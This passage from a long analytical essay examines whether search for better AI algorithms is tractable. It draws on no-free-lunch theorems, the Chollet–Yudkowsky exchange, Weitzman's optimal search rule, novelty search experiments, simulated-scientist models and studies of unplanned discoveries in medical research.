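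The theorem holds under a weaker condition than equal weight for every problem. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the exact condition, which other researchers had worked out in 2004. The theorem holds if and only if shuffling a problem's scores among its candidates never changes how likely the problem is. Real goldfields do not meet this condition. Gold occurs in veins and patches, so a map with the same amount of gold scattered at random is much less likely to be accurate.

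Wolpert and Macready knew that the problems people actually face are not weighted equally. But they warned that the existence of structure does not justify any particular method. The person choosing the method has to know what the structure is and build it into the method. In a later commentary, *No Free Lunch*, Strauss and Balasubramanian suspect that many papers would never be published if their authors had to explain how their methods get around the theorem.

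### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, drew a stronger conclusion in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He took the theorem to show that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, a problem-solving method is good or bad only for a particular problem, and human intelligence is specialised in the problem of being human. If so, he argued, nobody can make an agent arbitrarily more intelligent just by improving its brain. Its body, surroundings and problems would have to develop too.

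In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky's main argument was that the real world is structured, so performance averaged over all possible worlds is irrelevant. In his coin-flip example, someone who considers every sequence of flips equally likely will still put the chance of heads on the next flip at 50% after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule puts it at (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails, which is about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule does slightly worse than the 50% forecast if the coin is fair but much better if it is biased, even if the forecaster doesn't know about the bias in advance.

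People can also spot patterns that Laplace's rule misses, such as strict alternation between heads and tails. Yudkowsky concluded that some methods are more general than others in any world with regularities like ours. Humans, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon because what people learn on Earth about how things behave still holds there.

This succeeds as a reply to Chollet's use of the theorem. If the theorem ruled out an AI with greater general ability than humans, it would equally rule out humans having greater general ability than chimpanzees. The reply is now standard, and AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, has a short version. It doesn't refute Chollet's claim that minds need suitable experience, but Yudkowsky pointed out that needing some experience is different from needing a lot. The theorem has no bearing on whether an AI would need three days of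 experience or three decades.

The reply does not show that search is easy in a structured world. Yudkowsky's coin is a prediction problem, and accurate predictions can be useless for search. After a million wrong settings of the single-lamp panel, anyone can predict that the next setting will fail too. That prediction will almost certainly be correct, but it does not help find the right setting.

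Everitt and colleagues examined how much a very general kind of structure helps a searcher. They assumed that a computer program generates each problem and that shorter programs are more likely, which gives simple patterns extra weight. Under this assumption, some methods do beat others, but the average number of tries still grows in proportion to the size of the search space, whatever the method. This is because needle problems are simple too, so they also get plenty of weight. Specifying which setting of a panel of 100 switches is the needle takes about 100 bits, whereas specifying an arbitrary list of yes-or-no scores for all the settings takes 2¹⁰⁰ bits.

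The guaranteed proportion may be tiny. Everitt and colleagues mention a method that takes 100 bits to describe, for which it would be on the order of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. On the 100-switch panel, that guarantees only that a search takes at least about one try, so their theorem is no evidence that real searches are slow. It does show that simplicity alone does not make them fast, so anyone who expects an AI to find better algorithms quickly needs a more specific reason.

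### Choosing between a safe bet and a long shot

A searcher who has some information must still decide what to try first. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved one version of this problem, in which each of several closed boxes holds a prize of uncertain value *x* and costs *c* to open. The searcher knows the odds for every box, opens the boxes one at a time, and can stop at any point, keeping the best prize found so far.

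Weitzman proved that the best policy is to work out a *reservation value* *z* for each box. If there is no delay in opening the boxes, *z* is the solution to

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)],

where E stands for the average over the possible prizes. The right-hand side is the amount by which the box can be expected to improve on a prize of *z* that the searcher already has. At the reservation value, this improvement only just pays for opening the box. The searcher opens the box with the highest *z* first and stops when the best prize in hand is worth more than the *z* of every closed box.

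Suppose two boxes cost 5 each to open. One certainly contains 50. The other has a 5% chance of containing 1,000 and is otherwise empty. On average, each box is worth 45 after the cost of opening it. For the safe box, 5 = 50 − *z*, so *z* is 45. For the risky box, 5 = 0.05 × (1,000 − *z*), so *z* is 900. The searcher should open the risky box first because its *z* is higher.

The advantage is small. A searcher who opens the safe box first will still want to open the long shot, because a prize of 50 is far below 900, and will make 87.5 on average. Starting with the long shot raises the average to 87.75. The 0.25 difference comes from the 5% of cases in which the long shot pays off and the searcher saves the cost of opening the safe box.

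It can be best to try a long shot first, even when it looks worse in every respect. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two production technologies, alpha and omega, but will use only one. Alpha costs less to develop, takes half as long, has a higher average payoff and is less risky. On its own, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7. Yet a company that can try both should start with omega, which gives an expected value of 56.3 instead of 55.9. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of later work, explains that trying the option that looks worse can tell the searcher more about what to do next.

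This weakens the advantage Kruel saw in evolution's blindness. Under Weitzman's rule, a rational agent doing a targeted search will often look in unlikely places first if the prize is big enough.

However, the agent in Weitzman's model needs a list of boxes with known odds, and an unknown unknown is not on the list. Weitzman acknowledged that the model does not allow for new opportunities that turn up during the search. It also treats the boxes as independent, so opening one does not help the agent judge another, which excludes most signposts. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet gives an example of something that could not have been on a list. A person in 1517 could have looked at the design of a modern air conditioner without seeing that it would cool a house, because nobody yet knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure.

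A searcher could add a box labelled "something nobody has thought of", but its place in the order would depend on a guess about its chance of success. If opening the box costs 5 and the prize is 1,000, a 5% chance of success gives a reservation value of 900, a 1% chance gives 500, and a 0.5% chance gives 0. To use Weitzman's rule here, the searcher would need a way to estimate the chance of finding something without knowing what it is.

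### Estimating the chance of something new

Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind, and Good published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If a biologist traps 1,000 insects and 60 species turn up only once, the chance that the next insect belongs to a species not yet caught is about 6%.

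To see why, suppose that any one of the 1,000 insects had arrived last. It would have added a new species only if no other insect in the sample belonged to its species, which is true of 60 of the 1,000.

The estimate can guide a search for things that nobody has thought of, even though it does not describe the missing species. If the figure is 6% in one forest and 0.5% in another, a biologist looking for new species should set more traps in the first forest.

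The estimate is only a rough guide, though. It assumes that the next trap will catch insects from the same population in the same way, whereas researchers keep changing their methods in response to what they find. It also measures how common the unseen species are together, not how valuable they are. A species that accounts for one insect in a million would make almost no difference to the estimate, even if it were the only one worth finding, and revolutionary ideas may well be that rare and that valuable.

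### Anomalies as signposts

An anomaly can show both that a cause is missing and how large its effect is. Suppose the app whose daily sign-ups varied too much averages 10,000 sign-ups a day. The expected swing (standard deviation) is 100, which is a variance of 10,000. If the actual swing is 500, the variance is 250,000. Independent decisions explain only 10,000 of this, so something that affects many users at once must explain the other 240,000, which is equivalent to a swing of about 490 sign-ups.

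The anomaly also narrows the search, because the cause must be something the users share, such as a slow server, rather than one person's dislike of the colour scheme.

*You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring*, an essay by the data scientist who found the problem, adds that the delays had distorted the company's earlier experiments. For example, changing the order of two screens had put an extra screen before the slow one, which made the delay less noticeable, but the result had seemed to show which content users cared about. The company's tests had given plausible results even though it was asking the wrong question.

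The essay also retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about a researcher who tried to train rats to go to the third door along from wherever they started. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been the time before. The researcher repainted the doors, masked the smell of the food and covered the corridor, but the rats could still recognise the door. After each failure he knew that there was another cue and had one fewer place to look for it. The rats were using the sound of the floor, and he finally stopped them by setting the corridor in sand.

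The essay's general advice is to measure many things at once instead of running experiments that answer a single yes-or-no question. After Edward Jenner's smallpox vaccine, almost a century passed before anyone developed another. Then Louis Pasteur, who studied bacteria under a microscope, developed several in quick succession. This example supports broad exploration, but, as one reader objected, the more variables people measure, the more will seem related by chance. Out of 100 measurements unrelated to the result, about five will pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance.

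AI research also has anomalies. Children learn to speak after hearing far less language than AI models train on, which suggests that more efficient ways to learn exist. This mismatch indicates that something is missing, but by itself does little to show what it is.

Anomalies weaken but do not completely refute Kruel's premise that no signposts lead to unknown unknowns, even on the unasked-question reading. A searcher can notice an anomaly only if they have a fairly precise expectation and the unknown thing already affects something people measure, which an algorithm nobody has run does not.

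### A procedure for generating questions

Sinclair-Desgagné (2023), in *Mining for Unknown Unknowns*, proposes a systematic way to look for things nobody has thought of. It starts from a table that matches known objects with known attributes, such as drugs with their effects. The searcher then takes these steps:

1. Reverse the table, so that it marks the effects each drug is not known to have.
2. Find sets of drugs that all lack the same set of effects.
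3. Look through the combinations within each set for a real connection that everyone has missed. Sinclair-Desgagné calls this a *seed*.
4. Investigate the seed further, since it may lead to new drugs or new effects.

A table from 1930, for example, would have had a blank cell for aspirin and the prevention of blood clots. That blank was a seed, because aspirin does help prevent clots.

Sinclair-Desgagné proves that a seed exists whenever a future discovery includes at least one new connection between a known object and a known attribute. He also proves that every seed lies in the reversed table and that none is among the connections already recorded. The proofs are correct, but the results nearly follow from the meaning of "new", since a connection already in the table cannot be a discovery. The procedure is more useful for producing questions. Once somebody asks whether aspirin prevents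 clots, an unknown unknown has become a known unknown that a laboratory can test.

There are far too many questions to test them all. A table of 1,000 drugs and 1,000 effects with 1% of its cells filled has 990,000 blanks, and nothing in the table shows which of them matter. Finding all the sets in the second step can also take a great deal of computing. A table with *n* marks can have up to about 1.5 × 2^√(*n* + 1) sets, which for 9,999 marks is more than the number of settings on the 100-switch panel, though most tables have far fewer. Sinclair-Desgagné suggests using scientific knowledge to judge which connections are plausible, which would help a lot, but the signposts would then come from that knowledge rather than from the table.

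The guarantee also does not hold if a discovery involves no new link between things already in the table. A wholly new object with wholly new attributes leaves no seed, so the procedure can altogether miss discoveries on the out-of-reach reading. Sinclair-Desgagné writes that whether the scheme is fruitful in practice "remains to be seen".

### Which kind of problem an AI would face

Theorems about search assume some arrangement of good and bad candidates. Nobody knows how they are arranged among all possible learning algorithms, so we cannot settle mathematically whether looking for better ones is more like the single lamp or the dial. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how searchable a problem is. Everitt and colleagues found that simplicity is not a sufficient criterion, and they were unsure what a better one would look like.

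There is reason to expect something like the dial, because benchmarks give partial credit and researchers can change one part of a system at a time, such as the training data, the shape of the network or the rule for adjusting its settings. If an improvement to one part usually still helps after the others change, an AI could make steady progress without great insight.

But a radically different design may need several unfamiliar parts at once and do worse than existing systems until all are in place. The designer then couldn't tell from its benchmark scores that they were getting close. Both descriptions could be true of the same field, with long stretches of steady improvement and an occasional gap without clues.

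The time needed to cross such a gap depends mainly on its width. Suppose each trial takes an hour of computing and a new design works only if a certain number of yes-or-no choices are all correct. Trying every combination takes about six weeks for ten choices and about 120 years for twenty. With a million machines in parallel, twenty choices take about an hour and thirty take about six weeks, but forty take more than a century. Kruel's conclusion requires the important gaps to be too wide for an AI's resources, while Yudkowsky's forecast requires them to be narrow or an AI to find clues where people have seen none. We can learn how wide the gaps usually are only from the record of actual searches.

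## Computer simulations comparing goal-directed, novelty-seeking and random search

A computer can repeat the same search hundreds of times while researchers change only the rule for choosing what to try next. These experiments can show that a rule works on some problem, and often why, but not how many real problems resemble the simulated one, because the programmer decided where to put the dead ends.

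### How novelty search works

An evolutionary algorithm breeds computer programs much as farmers breed cattle. It scores every member of a population, copies the best ones with small random changes, and starts again with the copies. The score normally measures progress towards a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, left the goal out of the score. Their method, novelty search, rewards a candidate only for behaving differently from earlier ones:

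1. Run each candidate and describe its behaviour in numbers. For a robot in a maze, these were the coordinates of the spot where it stopped.
2. Find the *k* candidates with the most similar behaviour, looking both in the current population and in an archive of earlier candidates that were unusual when they first appeared.
3. Score the candidate by its mean distance from those neighbours, ρ(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ dist(*x*, μᵢ), where μᵢ is the *i*th nearest neighbour.
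4. If the score is above a set threshold, add the candidate to the archive.
5. Breed the candidates with the highest scores and repeat.

With *k* = 3, a robot whose nearest neighbours stopped 2, 3 and 4 units away scores 3. A robot that stopped in an empty corner, 20, 30 and 40 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 30 and is much more likely to have offspring. As more robots reach that corner, the score for stopping there falls.

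Novelty search still needs an evaluator, because the program tests every candidate against the goal and stops when one succeeds. The program does not use the test results to choose which candidates to try next.

### A maze with misleading dead ends

Lehman and Stanley's simulated robot has six sensors that measure the distance to the nearest wall and four that detect the direction of the goal. A small neural network uses these readings to control its steering and speed. The algorithm searches for a network that can drive the robot to the goal, not for a route. It begins with very simple networks and adds neurons and connections as it goes, which enlarges the search space.

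The experiment compared three versions of the algorithm that differed only in how they scored each robot. One used novelty, one used closeness to the goal when time ran out, and one assigned scores at random. Each version had 40 runs on each of two mazes, with up to 250,000 trials per run.

The hard maze is a deceptive problem because it has dead ends that run towards the goal. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end 20 units from the goal, with a wall in between, and another stops 100 units away on the only open route. Scoring by closeness favours the first robot, and its descendants end up at the same wall. The second robot is the stepping stone to the goal, but it leaves few descendants or none. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) explains that a score based on distance prunes the intermediate solutions that the search needs.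 Lehman and Stanley compare the problem to a Chinese finger trap, which tightens when you pull your fingers and releases them only after you push them further in.

| Which robots breed | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| The most novel | 40 of 40 runs | 39 of 40 runs |
| The closest to the goal | 40 of 40 runs | 3 of 40 runs |
| Random choice | 21 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs |

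Even on the medium maze, novelty search was about three times as fast as search guided by closeness to the goal, averaging 18,274 trials against 56,334. On the hard maze, goal-directed search did no better than random search.

Other researchers have found the same pattern. In *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), novelty search solved a hard maze in 93 of 100 runs, and in the most deceptive maze neither goal-directed nor random search succeeded once in 100 runs. *Emergence of Novelty in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2022) reports that goal-directed search never succeeded in 50 runs on either of its two harder mazes. On the hardest, novelty search succeeded in only 14 runs, and a newer method that also pushes candidates apart succeeded in 24. Novelty search's lead over goal-directed search in such mazes is well established, but its near-perfect record in the first experiment depended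 partly on the maze.

These results support only half of Kruel's fourth premise. Targeted search failed even though the programmers knew exactly what they wanted and could test for it. But the results count against Kruel's claim that a searcher who cannot aim must depend on luck, because novelty search succeeded almost ten times as often as random selection on the hard maze. Novelty search was guided by a record of what it had already tried, which any searcher can keep.

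Novelty search still needed an average of 35,109 trials to solve the hard maze. Running that many takes little computing time in a simple simulation. If each trial required an hour of training an AI system, that many trials would take four years on one machine, or about a day and a half on a thousand machines.

Mazes might suit novelty search unusually well, so Lehman and Stanley also tried it on a simulated two-legged robot that had to learn to walk. Falling forward can mislead a search for distance, because it covers more ground than a clumsy attempt to swing the legs. Over 50 runs, robots bred for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for robots bred for distance. The best robot of each kind walked 13.7 and 6.8 metres respectively. Novelty search's advantage on this harder problem was much smaller than in the maze.

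### Picbreeder and the case against ambitious goals

The idea for novelty search came from Picbreeder, a website that Kenneth Stanley's research group built for breeding pictures. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a set, and the program produced variations of them. Visitors could also publish a picture for others to develop further. Hersh (2015) reports in *Novelty Wins, “Straight Toward Objective” Loses!* that users were not especially good at producing the picture they wanted, but surprisingly often came across an attractive one they had not been looking for, which intrigued Stanley and his colleagues. Stanley himself bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, when the eyes moved down and began to resemble wheels.

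Stanley and Brian Woolley later tried to recreate some of these pictures by goal-directed evolution, using a program that kept whatever looked most like the target. When the target was a skull, the results were still poor after 30,000 generations. The skull's ancestors on Picbreeder had not looked like skulls, so the program threw such pictures away, and a more accurate measure of likeness would not have helped.

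In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman extend this to all human achievement. They accept that modest goals work, but argue that the stepping stones to ambitious goals do not resemble the final result, so measuring progress leads people astray. One of their examples is rock and roll, which grew out of jazz and blues although nobody in the early twentieth century was trying to invent it. They conclude that "the greatest achievements become less likely when they are made objectives". The mathematician Hersh welcomed the book as evidence for letting scientists follow their interests, even when the aim is to cure cancer or end poverty.

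The Picbreeder results are weaker evidence for this than they appear. A visitor succeeded by finding any attractive picture, but the program had to produce one particular skull. If one picture in a thousand were attractive and one in a billion looked like that skull, a random search would also find attractive pictures a million times as often as the skull. The skull's family tree is better evidence because it shows directly that a picture can descend from pictures that don't resemble it.

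Picbreeder supports searching without a fixed target, but a lifetime of looking at faces, cars and skulls guided its visitors. They could notice that a shape was promising before they could say what it might become.

An AI looking for better algorithms is in some ways more like a visitor than like the skull program, because any algorithm that scores higher will do. Unlike a visitor, it can't use most of the interesting algorithms.

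The book's thesis also needs a way to tell in advance which goals are too ambitious. In 1961, President Kennedy set the goal of landing people on the Moon, and it happened eight years later. Stanley and Lehman can answer that rocketry had already brought the Moon within reach. That seems right, but if every goal people reach counts as modest after the fact, no success can be evidence against the thesis. The rock and roll example has a similar weakness, since it shows that a new style can arise without a plan but not that a planned search for one would have failed.

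The 2011 paper is more cautious than the book. It warns against concluding that novelty search is "better" than goal-directed search, and acknowledges that novelty search applies no pressure to improve a solution once it has found one.

### What the experimenter already has to know

Much of novelty search's success depends on the maze being enclosed. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so a robot could always stop somewhere new in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search solved this version in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than goal-directed search, which solved it in 2 of 100. The space of possible algorithms is more like the open maze than the enclosed one, because endlessly many programs behave differently from one another and do nothing worthwhile.

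The result also depends on how behaviour is measured. In the maze, the programmers described each robot by where it stopped, and the goal was also a location. If they had counted each robot's left turns instead, the search would have collected robots with every possible number of turns, and most of them might never have left the first corridor.

Lehman and Stanley tested several other measures on the walled maze. Recording the robot's position 200 times during each trial, which gives 400 numbers, did not significantly harm the search. So a long description need not be a problem, at least when walls limit what the robot can do. Dividing the maze into a coarse grid of 16 squares and recording only the final square made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Only 11 of 40 runs succeeded when the measure was distance from the goal. Under that measure, all robots at the same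 distance count as alike, so a robot stuck in a dead end can prevent one on the open route from counting as new.

Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, conclude that the experimenter needs to know beforehand which features of behaviour affect success, though not how they affect it. The behaviour measure therefore gives the search some guidance, but fairly little. Someone who knows only that location matters can use novelty search, but would need to know the right route to reward progress along it.

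They also worked out that an ideal measure would treat two candidates as the same if their descendants had the same chances of success, so that the search wasted no time exploring both. But to calculate those chances, one would have to know how well all the possible descendants perform, which would make the search unnecessary. In practice, people have to guess which differences matter. An AI searching for new kinds of algorithm would also have to guess, or learn from earlier searches which descriptions had been useful.

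### Combining novelty with a goal

Other researchers tried novelty search on a task with far more possible solutions than the maze. They found that selecting for novelty alone was no better than selecting for performance, but that mixing the two helped.

Mixtures of this kind are now common. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery*, describe abandoning goals altogether as restrictive in practice, because two candidates can behave alike and differ greatly in how well they perform. The simplest remedy is a weighted score,

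*F*(*x*) = *w* × *f*(*x*) + (1 − *w*) × ρ(*x*),

where *f* is performance, ρ is novelty and *w* is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a familiar candidate has a performance of 0.9 and a novelty of 0.1, and a strange one has 0.4 and 0.8. With *w* = 0.5, the strange candidate wins by 0.6 to 0.5. With *w* = 0.8, the familiar one wins by 0.74 to 0.48. The weight decides how much performance the search will give up for the sake of trying something different, and no value suits every problem.

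*Quality-diversity* methods divide behaviours into types and keep the best candidate of each type, instead of ranking all candidates by a single score. A slow robot is therefore kept if it is the best of those that reach its part of the maze. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system for improving programs, also keeps a diverse population.

Liu and colleagues' own method runs several related novelty searches at once, pushing them towards different regions and sharing useful finds between them. In their tests, which included deceptive mazes, this produced a wider range of behaviours than separate searches did, and adding a performance score helped on problems with deceptive goals. Lehman and Stanley first described novelty search in 2008. Eighteen years later, researchers still use novelty to escape from dead ends, but they seldom rely on it alone.

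Novelty-seeking also faces the "noisy TV" problem, in which a robot rewarded for seeing new things could watch television static forever, since no two screens of static are alike. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, discuss one proposed answer, which is to reward a find only if it is both new and possible to learn from. They also see a limitation in accumulating stepping stones. A system may store a complete skill and replay it in a similar situation without breaking it into parts it could use elsewhere. A robot that has learned to walk, for example, may have no separate skill of keeping its balance to use in climbing. If they are right, an AI with a large archive will also need to combine parts of old solutions in new ways.

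### Simulated scientists who experiment at random

Marina Dubova, Arseny Moskvichev and Kevin Zollman applied a similar comparison to science in *Against theory-motivated experimentation*, published in February 2026 and available as a preprint since 2022. In their model, a group of simulated scientists tries to learn about an artificial world. The Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026) compares this world to an alien species whose height, weight, brain size and reactions to various tests are related in ways the scientists have to discover.

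Each scientist is an *autoencoder*, a small neural network that squeezes an observation down to a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. The compressed description serves as the scientist's theory. The scientists repeatedly choose an experiment, add the result to their data, adjust their theories and share data and theories with one another. The researchers compared these ways of choosing:

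- *Confirmation*: look where the current theory should do well.
- *Falsification*: look where it should do badly.
- *Crucial experiments*: look where two theories disagree.
- *Novelty*: look far from earlier observations.
- *Random choice*: pick any experiment in the space.

The model measures success in two ways. Perceived success is how well a theory accounts for the data the scientists collected, and objective success is how well it accounts for a representative sample of the whole world. Random choice led to the theories with the greatest objective success. Scientists who tried to confirm theories, refute them or settle disagreements did well on perceived success but badly on objective success.

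For example, suppose the truth is *y* = *x*² for *x* between 0 and 10, and every theory has to be a straight line. A scientist who experiments only between 0 and 2 will settle on roughly *y* = 2*x* − 0.7. The typical error of this line is about 0.3 on the scientist's own data, but about 34 over the full range. A scientist who samples the full range will settle on roughly *y* = 10*x* − 16.7, which has a typical error of about 7.5 over that range. The first scientist has more reason to be pleased, having seen much smaller errors, even though the second scientist's theory is much better.

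This result appears to contradict the maze experiments, where random selection did badly. But a simulated scientist can run any experiment at any time, while the maze algorithm has to breed a network that can drive to the far end of the corridor before a robot can finish there. Random choice works well when every part of the space is equally easy to reach. When reaching one place depends on having reached another, a searcher needs stepping stones, and random choice is a slow way to collect them. Better AI algorithms may well depend on stepping stones too, because researchers often build new methods out of parts of earlier ones.

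Dubova wrote that all three researchers had expected falsification and crucial experiments to do best, in a discussion under Jessica Hullman's *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, a blog post about the preprint. They then ran many more simulations without finding any case where a theory-driven strategy did better. This makes it unlikely that they built the model to get the answer they wanted, though the model could still be unrealistic. Dubova told the Santa Fe Institute that it is too early for scientists to give up carefully designed experiments.

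### A test with theories from psychology

In *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research* (2023), Musslick, Hewson and colleagues replaced the artificial world with four established models from psychology. These describe how people sort objects, choose between gambles, name the ink colour of a printed colour word, and switch between tasks. The simulated scientist used logistic regression, a standard statistical method that psychologists can interpret more easily than an autoencoder.

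Each run began with 10 experiments and added 10 more in each of 50 rounds. The researchers then measured the error of the final theory over all possible experiments. They made 20 runs for each combination of strategy and psychological model, 400 in all. Besides novelty and falsification, they tested a strategy that chose experiments where the theory's predictions were least certain and one that chose experiments where the predictions of two versions of the theory differed most. The table shows the number of psychological models on which each strategy did better or worse than random choice by a statistically significant margin.

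| Strategy | Better than random | No clear difference | Worse than random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Least confident | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Disagreement between two models | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Falsification | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Random choice lost only one of the sixteen comparisons. Some of its wins were large, with falsification ending with about 25% more error on sorting objects and 23% more on task switching. Its one loss was to falsification on gambles, by about 2%. The theories of gambles were poor under every strategy, with an average squared error of about 0.39. Always predicting a 50% chance would have given an error of at most 0.25.

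Musslick and colleagues think the theory-driven strategies lost because they sampled too narrow a part of the space. Their figures only partly support this. The least-confident strategy collected responses with about a tenth or less of the variance that random choice produced, yet its theories were as accurate on three of the four psychological models. The researchers also cite a correlation of 0.51 between the variance of the data and the final error, but a positive correlation would mean that more varied data went with larger errors. This may only reflect pooling four tasks of different difficulty.

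The follow-up therefore confirms that random choice can be hard to beat in a more realistic setting, but doesn't establish why. It also omits what Musslick and colleagues call the most challenging part of finding a theory, which is working out its form. Their simulated scientist was given the form at the start and only had to fill in the numbers.

### When there is too much to sample

The psychological models had between three and six factors that an experimenter could vary. Sorting objects involved four factors with eight settings each, which gave 4,096 possible experiments. A run of 510 experiments was about an eighth of that number. Few real scientists can try such a large share of the possible experiments.

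In the comments on Hullman's post, one reader objected that the number of possible experiments grows exponentially with the number of factors, and expected random sampling to do much worse than theory-driven design. Suppose an effect appears only if each of several factors is in the right tenth of its range, just as the lamp on the single-lamp panel lights only when every switch is right. With three factors, 510 random experiments have about a 40% chance of finding the effect at least once. With six, the chance is about one in 2,000.

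Adding factors that make no difference does not change these odds. If three factors matter and a hundred others do not, the chance is still about 40%, although it is harder to tell afterwards which three were responsible. A theory can help by ruling out most of the hundred, but a wrong theory may rule out one of the three, and then no number of experiments will find the effect.

Hullman, a computer scientist, raised the more basic objection that nobody can sample at random from a space without first saying what is in it, which already takes a theory of what might matter. Another reader added that in real science the list of possible variables is endless and changes as people learn more. Dubova agreed that her model was too simple in this respect, but replied that scientists designing a particular experiment often do choose from a limited list, and that her results are compatible with using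 a theory to draw up the list. This defence is sensible, but it means that random choice explores broadly only within a space that somebody has already described. It can't reach what lies outside that space or show what should be added to it.

When researchers can describe the space, random sampling can correct for their habits in choosing what to test. Hullman mentions a criticism of studies that tested people's confidence with questions such as whether Rome or New York is further south. Most people pick Rome because it is warmer, but the answer is New York. A set of such questions makes people look overconfident, and pairs of large cities chosen at random would test them more fairly. Another reader described a similar problem in economics, where researchers disagreed about whether Nash equilibrium, a standard theory, predicts how people play games. Supporters kept choosing games in which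 it worked and opponents games in which it failed, until others proposed testing it on games picked at random.

The reader who expected random sampling to do badly allowed that it could win if the most popular theory were stuck in a dead end and scientists had little chance to pursue the alternatives, a situation he thought "could very well be quite common". How common it is depends on how real scientists work, which the simulations don't measure.

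## Studies of human research: how often discoveries were unplanned, and what broad exploration yields

The most familiar evidence about how scientists make discoveries comes from stories of lucky accidents. The American sociologist Robert Merton collected these for decades under the name *serendipity*, which means making a useful discovery without expecting to. Yaqub (2016), in *Serendipity*, used Merton's archive to compile 118 examples and sorted them by what the researcher had been looking for and what problem the discovery solved.

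| Aim of the search | What it solved | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A particular problem | A different problem | Pfizer tested Viagra as a treatment for angina, and the trials showed that it treated erectile dysfunction |
| A particular problem | The same problem, by an unexpected route | John Cade suspected that uric acid played a part in mania and tried its lithium salt, but it was the lithium that worked |
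| Nothing in particular | A problem people already had | Constantin Fahlberg noticed a sweet taste on his hands after laboratory work and so discovered saccharin |
| Nothing in particular | A problem that came up later | Édouard Benedictus dropped a flask that cracked without falling apart, and later used the effect to make safety glass |

Some of these examples support the haystack argument better than others. Cade's discovery fits the open-answer reading, because he had a problem and could see whether patients improved. Pfizer was not looking for what it found, but many men had wanted such a drug, so the need was already known. Only Benedictus clearly had a solution before he had a problem to apply it to. Yaqub concludes that serendipity does not necessarily strengthen the case for basic research or weaken the case for targeted research.

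### Which discoveries become stories

Merton thought many of the stories were exaggerated or just legends. He wrote reminders in the margins to check whether they were authentic, but could rarely convince himself that they were.

One of Yaqub's examples shows the difficulty. In 1942, doctors at Yale treated a lymphoma patient with a chemical related to mustard gas. They had reason to try it, because earlier research had shown that mustard gas destroys white blood cells, and lymphoma is a cancer of those cells. But in the usual account, modern chemotherapy began by accident in 1943, when an explosion exposed soldiers to mustard gas and investigators noticed that the soldiers' white blood cell counts were falling.

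People also apply the word "serendipity" loosely. Paul Ehrlich's syphilis drug Salvarsan is listed as an example, although it was the 606th preparation in a deliberate search for a chemical that would kill the microbe without harming the patient. Ehrlich could not predict which preparation would work, but he knew what he wanted and had a test for it.

Even if every story were true, we could not use them to work out how often unplanned research succeeds. Suppose that 1,000 planned projects lead to 30 important discoveries and 1,000 unplanned ones lead to 10. If writers retell half of the accidents but only a tenth of the planned successes, their readers will hear about five accidents and three planned discoveries. They will not hear about the 990 unplanned projects that led to no important discovery, and they will think that unplanned research works better, although it succeeded only a third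 as often.

Published papers are biased in the other direction. The biologist Peter Medawar complained in the 1960s that scientists write up their research as if they had moved in an orderly way from evidence to conclusion, leaving out the guesses and false starts. Historians who relied on these papers would therefore miss many accidents.

### Comparing grants with the papers they produced

Comparing what scientists proposed with what they published, across a large body of research, can avoid relying on memorable cases. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison for about 91,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest single funder of biomedical research.

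People have argued about planning at the NIH since the 1940s. In 1946, the first director of its grants programme opposed targeting because "the bypaths often lead to more important findings". Patients' groups and members of Congress have often disagreed, and have pressed for money for particular diseases because they believe it will produce advances against them.

The comparison worked as follows:

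1. The NIH labels each grant with categories from a list of nearly 300 diseases, conditions and research areas. The average grant in the sample had about six.
2. The researchers trained a text classifier on the summaries of grants, so that it learned to predict the NIH's labels from the wording.
3. They used the classifier to label the summaries of the papers that came out of the grants. Some papers had more than one grant, so about 716,000 papers gave 1.25 million pairs of a grant and a paper.
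4. They called a category "unexpected" if the paper had it and the grant did not.

For example, if a grant is labeled "diabetes" and "obesity" and a resulting paper is labeled "diabetes" and "kidney disease", half of the paper's categories are unexpected. Because some NIH categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", the researchers repeated the count after merging the whole list into 32 groups.

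| | Original categories | Similar categories merged |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with at least one unexpected category | 70% | 58% |
| Average share of a paper's categories that were unexpected | 40% | 33% |
| Papers with only unexpected categories | 13% | 11% |

Some unexpected categories will be classifier errors. If a paper has six labels and each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 26%. Aslan and colleagues estimated the error rate for each category and randomly removed unexpected labels to match, which reduced the 70% only to 66%. However, they measured those error rates on grant summaries, and the classifier may do worse on papers, which scientists write for a different purpose.

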